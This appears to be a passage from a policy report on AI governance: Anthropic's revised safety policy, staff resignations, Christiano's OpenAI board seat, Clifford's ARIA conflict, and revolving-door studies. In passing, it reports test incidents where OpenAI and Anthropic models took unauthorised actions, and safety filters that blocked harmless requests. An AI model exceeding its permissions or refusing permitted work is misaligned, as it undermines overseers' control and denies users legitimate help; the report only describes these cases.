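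According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped while others carried on, less responsible companies would take the lead. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, led the work on the new version and defended it publicly at length. Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years its models might well be capable enough that the old policy would require protecting them from theft by hostile states. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without stopping development, possibly for years, and he expected that a company that paused alone would simply look alarmist.

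He also thought the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have had such serious consequences that staff were under constant pressure to argue that it hadn't. Under the new version, the company instead publishes reports on the risks of all its models, a plan with ambitious but achievable safety goals, and recommendations for the whole industry. His diagnosis is believable, and it also supports Scholl's worry, because he is an insider who saw commercial stakes distort safety assessments.

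Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company, and others said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had never expected companies to pause voluntarily for long. He had hoped their policies would lead to regulation, which had not come. But he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic was committed to acting alone.

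In 2024, Karnofsky described his work as promoting "precommitments" to have protections ready in time, or else to pause until they were. Two years later he was arguing against such commitments by a single company. He moved less far than the critics suggest, because METR's original proposal, which he had helped to develop in 2023, already let a company continue if reckless competitors were racing ahead. He may have changed his mind because of what he learned from watching the policy in use, but he also had an enormous conflict of interest. Forbes put each co-founder's fortune, including his wife's, at about $3.7 billion when Anthropic was worth $183 billion, and a long pause would have threatened hers. Nothing public shows that this influenced him, but Anthropic could have defended the policy change more easily if someone with less to lose had led it.

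Karnofsky gives a better example of safety staff changing the company. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons, which took work from many departments and annoyed some customers when the filters blocked harmless requests. He believes this would not have happened without the policy. His evidence is his own account, but he describes the drawbacks specifically. The example suggests that safety staff can win burdensome precautions that still let the company compete. But the most influential safety hire argued for keeping the company's options open on the decision that might have stopped it from competing.

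### Dissent before and after the share sale

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit cited Anthropic's dropped pause commitment as an example.

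More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Some have commercial interests, such as a co-founder of Hugging Face, which promotes open models. Irving's signature is the most relevant to movement between employers, because he criticised Anthropic in public after working at two rival labs and UK AISI. This is some evidence that a shared background does not keep everyone in the field from speaking out, although he had left the institute by then.

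Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned early in 2026 with a letter warning of a world "in peril" (Landymore, *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*). Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, left in September. He said of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before he would have received any of its shares. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a way of raising the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that competition would force it to.

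Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He considered the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that senior employees were more worried than junior ones.

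Anthropic's staff can say alarming things in public. But saying that AI may be catastrophic is close to the company's own message and much easier than opposing a particular release. Neither Hubinger nor Marks called on Anthropic to stop. We would learn more about how free staff are if a serving employee publicly fought a specific decision and kept the job.

There is one sign that collective pressure from staff had an effect. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter had more than 1,300 signatures by September, and Nolan reported that, partly in response to it, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. The incidents were themselves a strong reason to pause, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, so it is hard to say how much the rest of the staff contributed. The effect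 was also limited. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

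## Officials who join AI companies, and the rules on conflicts of interest

### Paul Christiano's seat at OpenAI

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He had left OpenAI in 2021, and since April 2024 he had worked for the US institute that tests OpenAI's models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also join the company's board, but the Foundation says he is a non-voting observer there.

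Christiano's seat on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee probably matters more. When OpenAI (2024) set up the committee, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, helped lead it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, now chairs it, and it has the final say over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. The best argument for Christiano's move is that he now shares a power he never had in government, because CAISI could test a model but could not stop a company from releasing it.

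In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable, but he thought a developer could do a lot alone, for example by slowing down or publishing evidence about its safeguards. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

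That standard applies to Christiano's own appointment. Outsiders can see whether OpenAI delays a model or gives testers more time with it, but they cannot see what he argues in committee. Unless the committee publishes its decisions and reasons, his presence is a weak reason to trust OpenAI more.

He has at least kept speaking in public. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the labs should pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. Patel (2026) noted in *Paul Christiano* that he was speaking as a private citizen. His proposal goes further than general alarm about AI, because OpenAI would have to stop something it is doing now.

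### What his recusal covers

Accounts differ on whether Christiano left the government. Axios put his CAISI post in the past tense. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but was still a senior technical adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement, the most direct source, describes him as a current senior adviser at CAISI. Most likely, he had given up his job as the centre's head of AI safety and stayed on as an adviser. He may have left since, because Patel introduced him in November only as a former official. Patel also called him the current head of ARC, so in September Christiano apparently had roles in a safety nonprofit, a government institute and a frontier lab at the same time.

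The Foundation said that Christiano, as a government adviser, would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations also prevents him from testing rivals' models, which recusal from OpenAI matters alone would not have done. A harsh report on a competitor could help OpenAI, and Christiano has old ties to Anthropic. He was once a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Financial News reported that he had lived with Dario Amodei in the mid-2010s.

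General test standards are harder to classify. A standard for measuring whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon applies to every developer, so it may not count as a matter related to OpenAI or as a model evaluation. Yet an OpenAI director could favour the methods OpenAI already uses, perhaps without noticing. Federal law probably fills part of this gap. It is a crime for an official to take part in a "particular matter" that affects the finances of an organisation the official helps to direct, unless the government grants a waiver or an exemption applies. A rule aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies can be such a matter, so a standard written for half a dozen frontier labs might qualify, but broad advice on AI policy would not. The centre's budget is also awkward, because ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to increase it.

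Recusal does even less to protect rivals' confidential results. Christiano had worked on evaluations for more than two years before he joined the board, so he may already know where competitors' models are weak. Federal law forbids officials to disclose companies' trade secrets, but any he knows could still influence him when the committee discusses a release. If CAISI stopped showing him new results, what he knows would soon be out of date. The Foundation's promise covers only his government work, so it does not commit him to stay out of OpenAI's decisions about CAISI, such as how much access to give its testers.

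This arrangement served the government badly, because his recusal kept him from running the tests it had hired him to run. Leaving the government altogether would have resolved the conflict of interest more clearly, and by then CAISI would have lost little.

### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Britain had a similar dispute in the same week, over a public research funder. Matt Clifford, an investor, helped build the taskforce that became UK AISI and later wrote the government's plan for using AI in the economy. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, since it began in 2022. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would be its managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA.

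His department had already approved this. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament that officials had learned of the new job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use information from ARIA to help the company. ARIA also had a commercial licence with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, so he would have chaired one of his employer's customers. Anthropic said he had no part in the licence discussions, which ARIA's executives handled with outside lawyers.

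On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made and whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to resolve (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford announced his resignation three days later. Onwurah called it the right decision but said that "important questions remain" (Jones, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). On the same day Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked the government to publish its assessments and to say whether it would review the rules on moves into big technology companies (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

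The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced Clifford out. Clifford said that nobody had asked him to resign and that he had decided to go so that his new job would not distract from ARIA's work. Both accounts can be true, since a public letter from a committee chair can put pressure on someone without asking them to resign. But Clifford had planned to keep both jobs and changed his mind within two days of Onwurah's letter, so the criticism very probably influenced his decision. The Next Web noted that nobody had accused him of doing anything improper.

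McDonald's reply of 18 September let Clifford stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. The new safeguards were stricter than the ones officials had thought sufficient for an indefinite overlap:

- Clifford had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
- ARIA could agree no partnerships with Anthropic while he remained.
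- ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

McDonald also asked officials to look at how the department could strengthen its handling of conflicts of interest. He summarised the August assessment without publishing it, and he did not directly answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough.

Clifford's case suggests that recusal works when a conflict affects only a few decisions that officials can identify in advance, but much of ARIA's work relates to AI. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* pointed out that ARIA's chair sees confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy, and that Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026. Recusal cannot cover a takeover that Anthropic has not yet considered. The department could have seen this in August,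 but it acted only when MPs made it do so.

### Elizabeth Kelly, Rishi Sunak and the count of former officials

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, left in February 2025. She had overseen the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She joined Anthropic later that year and is its head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Her job there is to spread the benefits of AI, which is not closely related to testing. American law did not stop her from taking it. The main federal restriction on former officials limits whom they may lobby. It would probably bar her for life from representing Anthropic to the government over the testing agreement she oversaw, but she could advise colleagues on it privately.

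Rishi Sunak, who announced the British institute as prime minister, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, with his fees going to charity. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then reviewed such jobs, found no sign that the post was a reward for anything he had done in office, but was more worried about the appearance of privileged access. ACOBA's *Business appointment application* (2025) limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and barred him from lobbying the British government, contacting it on Anthropic's behalf or advising on bids for its contracts.

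These limits ran for two years from July 2024, when Sunak left office. ACOBA imposed them 14 months later, so they bound him at Anthropic for less than a year. Only the ban on using privileged information had no end date. As an MP, Sunak remains subject to Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying.

These cases are part of a larger movement that includes many people with no background in AI safety. The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, searched for senior Biden officials who had gone to AI companies. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 on 3 August, and the total soon passed 100. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). The tracker also covers chip makers, defence companies, consultancies, lobby groups and venture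 capital firms, so OpenAI and Anthropic together account for only about a third of the names.

The list shows that AI companies have hired many former officials, but it does not measure their influence. The researchers did not compare the total with the number of officials who left government for other industries, or check whether any policy changed after a hire. Some of the people counted have jobs with little connection to AI regulation, such as managing a child safety project at Meta. The list also leaves out Republicans. Anthropic put Chris Liddell, a White House official from Trump's first term, on its board in February 2026, and OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, that November.

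The project worries mainly about people who move from AI companies back into government. It wants the next Democratic administration to keep them out of senior posts, especially those dealing with AI policy or government purchasing. A ban on everyone from the industry would make it harder to staff an institute like CAISI, so a rule that treated testers and lobbyists differently would be better.

### What each safeguard can do

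Governments have four main tools for conflicts of interest.

| Tool | What it addresses | US rules | UK rules | Cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden financial stakes | Senior officials publish their holdings, including a spouse's; many others report privately | Officials and board members declare interests, and departments publish some of them | Low |
| Recusal | Stakes and loyalties in particular decisions | Officials must avoid matters that affect their own finances, a spouse's or a prospective employer's, and usually matters involving an employer they left within the past year | Departments set terms case by case under codes of conduct | Low for the recruit, high for an institute that needs the recruit's work |
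| Divestment | Financial stakes | An agency can order a sale, and the official can often defer the tax on it | Departments agree terms case by case | High for lab staff with valuable shares |
| Cooling-off period | Hopes of a job, fresh secrets and useful contacts | Senior officials cannot lobby their old agency for at least a year, but can take a job at once | Former ministers and top officials normally cannot lobby for two years, and the most senior normally wait three months before taking a job | High for testers if it covers jobs at labs |

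Divestment is the most reliable of these because it removes the official's financial interest. It can be very expensive for people from frontier labs, as with Hogarth's Anthropic shares, and it doesn't remove conflicts that come from friendships or hopes of a job. The American tax deferral is a sensible way to reduce the cost, and Britain could copy it.

Disclosure takes little effort, but it only helps if somebody acts on what it reveals. Officials knew about Clifford's new job for a month before it became public, and they approved the arrangement anyway. Publishing the proposed safeguards before he started would have given MPs the chance to object earlier.

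Of the four measures, only a cooling-off period deals directly with a tester's hope of working at a lab. Neither American nor British rules provide for this well. American law lets a tester join a lab the day after leaving. The British rules are strictest for ministers and top officials, while the engineers who run the tests may face few conditions or none. The British rules are also not statutory. The government abolished ACOBA in October 2025 and gave its work to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards and the Civil Service Commission. In openDemocracy, the campaigner Tom Darling called for a statutory cooling-off period for policymakers who join companies affected by their policies.

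The government would need to pay testers during such a period, because they have few other places to go. Suppose UK AISI paid 20 departing testers a year £145,000 each, the top salary below its senior leadership, to stay away from the labs for 12 months. This would cost £2.9 million, or about 4% of the institute's annual budget. CAISI, with its much smaller budget, would find this harder to afford. Even with pay, some recruits would turn down the job, because a year away from the newest models is a long time in this field. Six months might be a reasonable compromise, since knowledge of a particular model's weaknesses also goes out of date quickly.

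None of these tools does much about shared outlook, for which mixed teams and repeatable tests are more useful.

### Studies of revolving doors elsewhere

No study has yet measured whether AI testers treat future employers leniently. The closest evidence comes from other American agencies, where researchers could compare many decisions by officials who later left.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, links patent examiners' decisions to the firms that later hired them, mostly law firms that file patents for clients. Examiners granted these firms roughly 13% to 18% more patents. They were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. This is strong evidence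 that the hope of a job can make officials more lenient, because friendship with one firm would not explain why examiners also favoured other possible employers.

Ed deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages the SEC won, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had been tougher on average, which suggests they were trying to show future employers their skill. However, the study found some signs of softer enforcement among lawyers based in Washington.

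The jobs explain much of the difference. A patent examiner decides alone, few people notice one generous decision, and the law firm benefits from it directly. An SEC lawyer fights a public case against skilled opponents, and a law firm that wants a good litigator has little reason to hire one who lost on purpose. The studies also measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for favours to particular firms, while deHaan and colleagues mainly looked at how tough lawyers were overall, which could miss leniency towards one future employer.

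An AI tester, like a patent examiner, may be judging a future employer, but can also impress employers by being tough, as an SEC lawyer can. Labs usually want to know about flaws before criminals find them, so they have reason to hire testers who are thorough in private, even if they dislike embarrassing public reports.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can ban a model, so a lenient tester could only help a company by leaving out a difficult test, describing a result mildly or delaying a report. Such a favour is worth less than the legal right a patent examiner can grant, because the company could have released its model anyway, but it is harder to detect because there is no record of approvals and refusals to count. In December 2026 a British minister told MPs that UK AISI "maintains strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and still tests leading models before release (UK Parliament,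 *USA*, 2026). The institute's need for access to models could therefore also explain a mild report. To find bias linked to testers' career prospects, researchers would need to compare the confidential reports of testers who later joined a lab with those of colleagues who did not, and then compare both with what the institute published.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies might capture it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers discuss, 13 advocacy, ten capture of academic research, nine control over information and seven cultural capture through status. Movement between jobs was not among the channels they named most often. The opinions of 17 people cannot show how common any of these channels is, and experts may notice lobbying more easily than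 a quiet change in someone's career plans. Still, the answers are a reason not to expect too much from conflict-of-interest rules, since a company can set the agenda without hiring officials.
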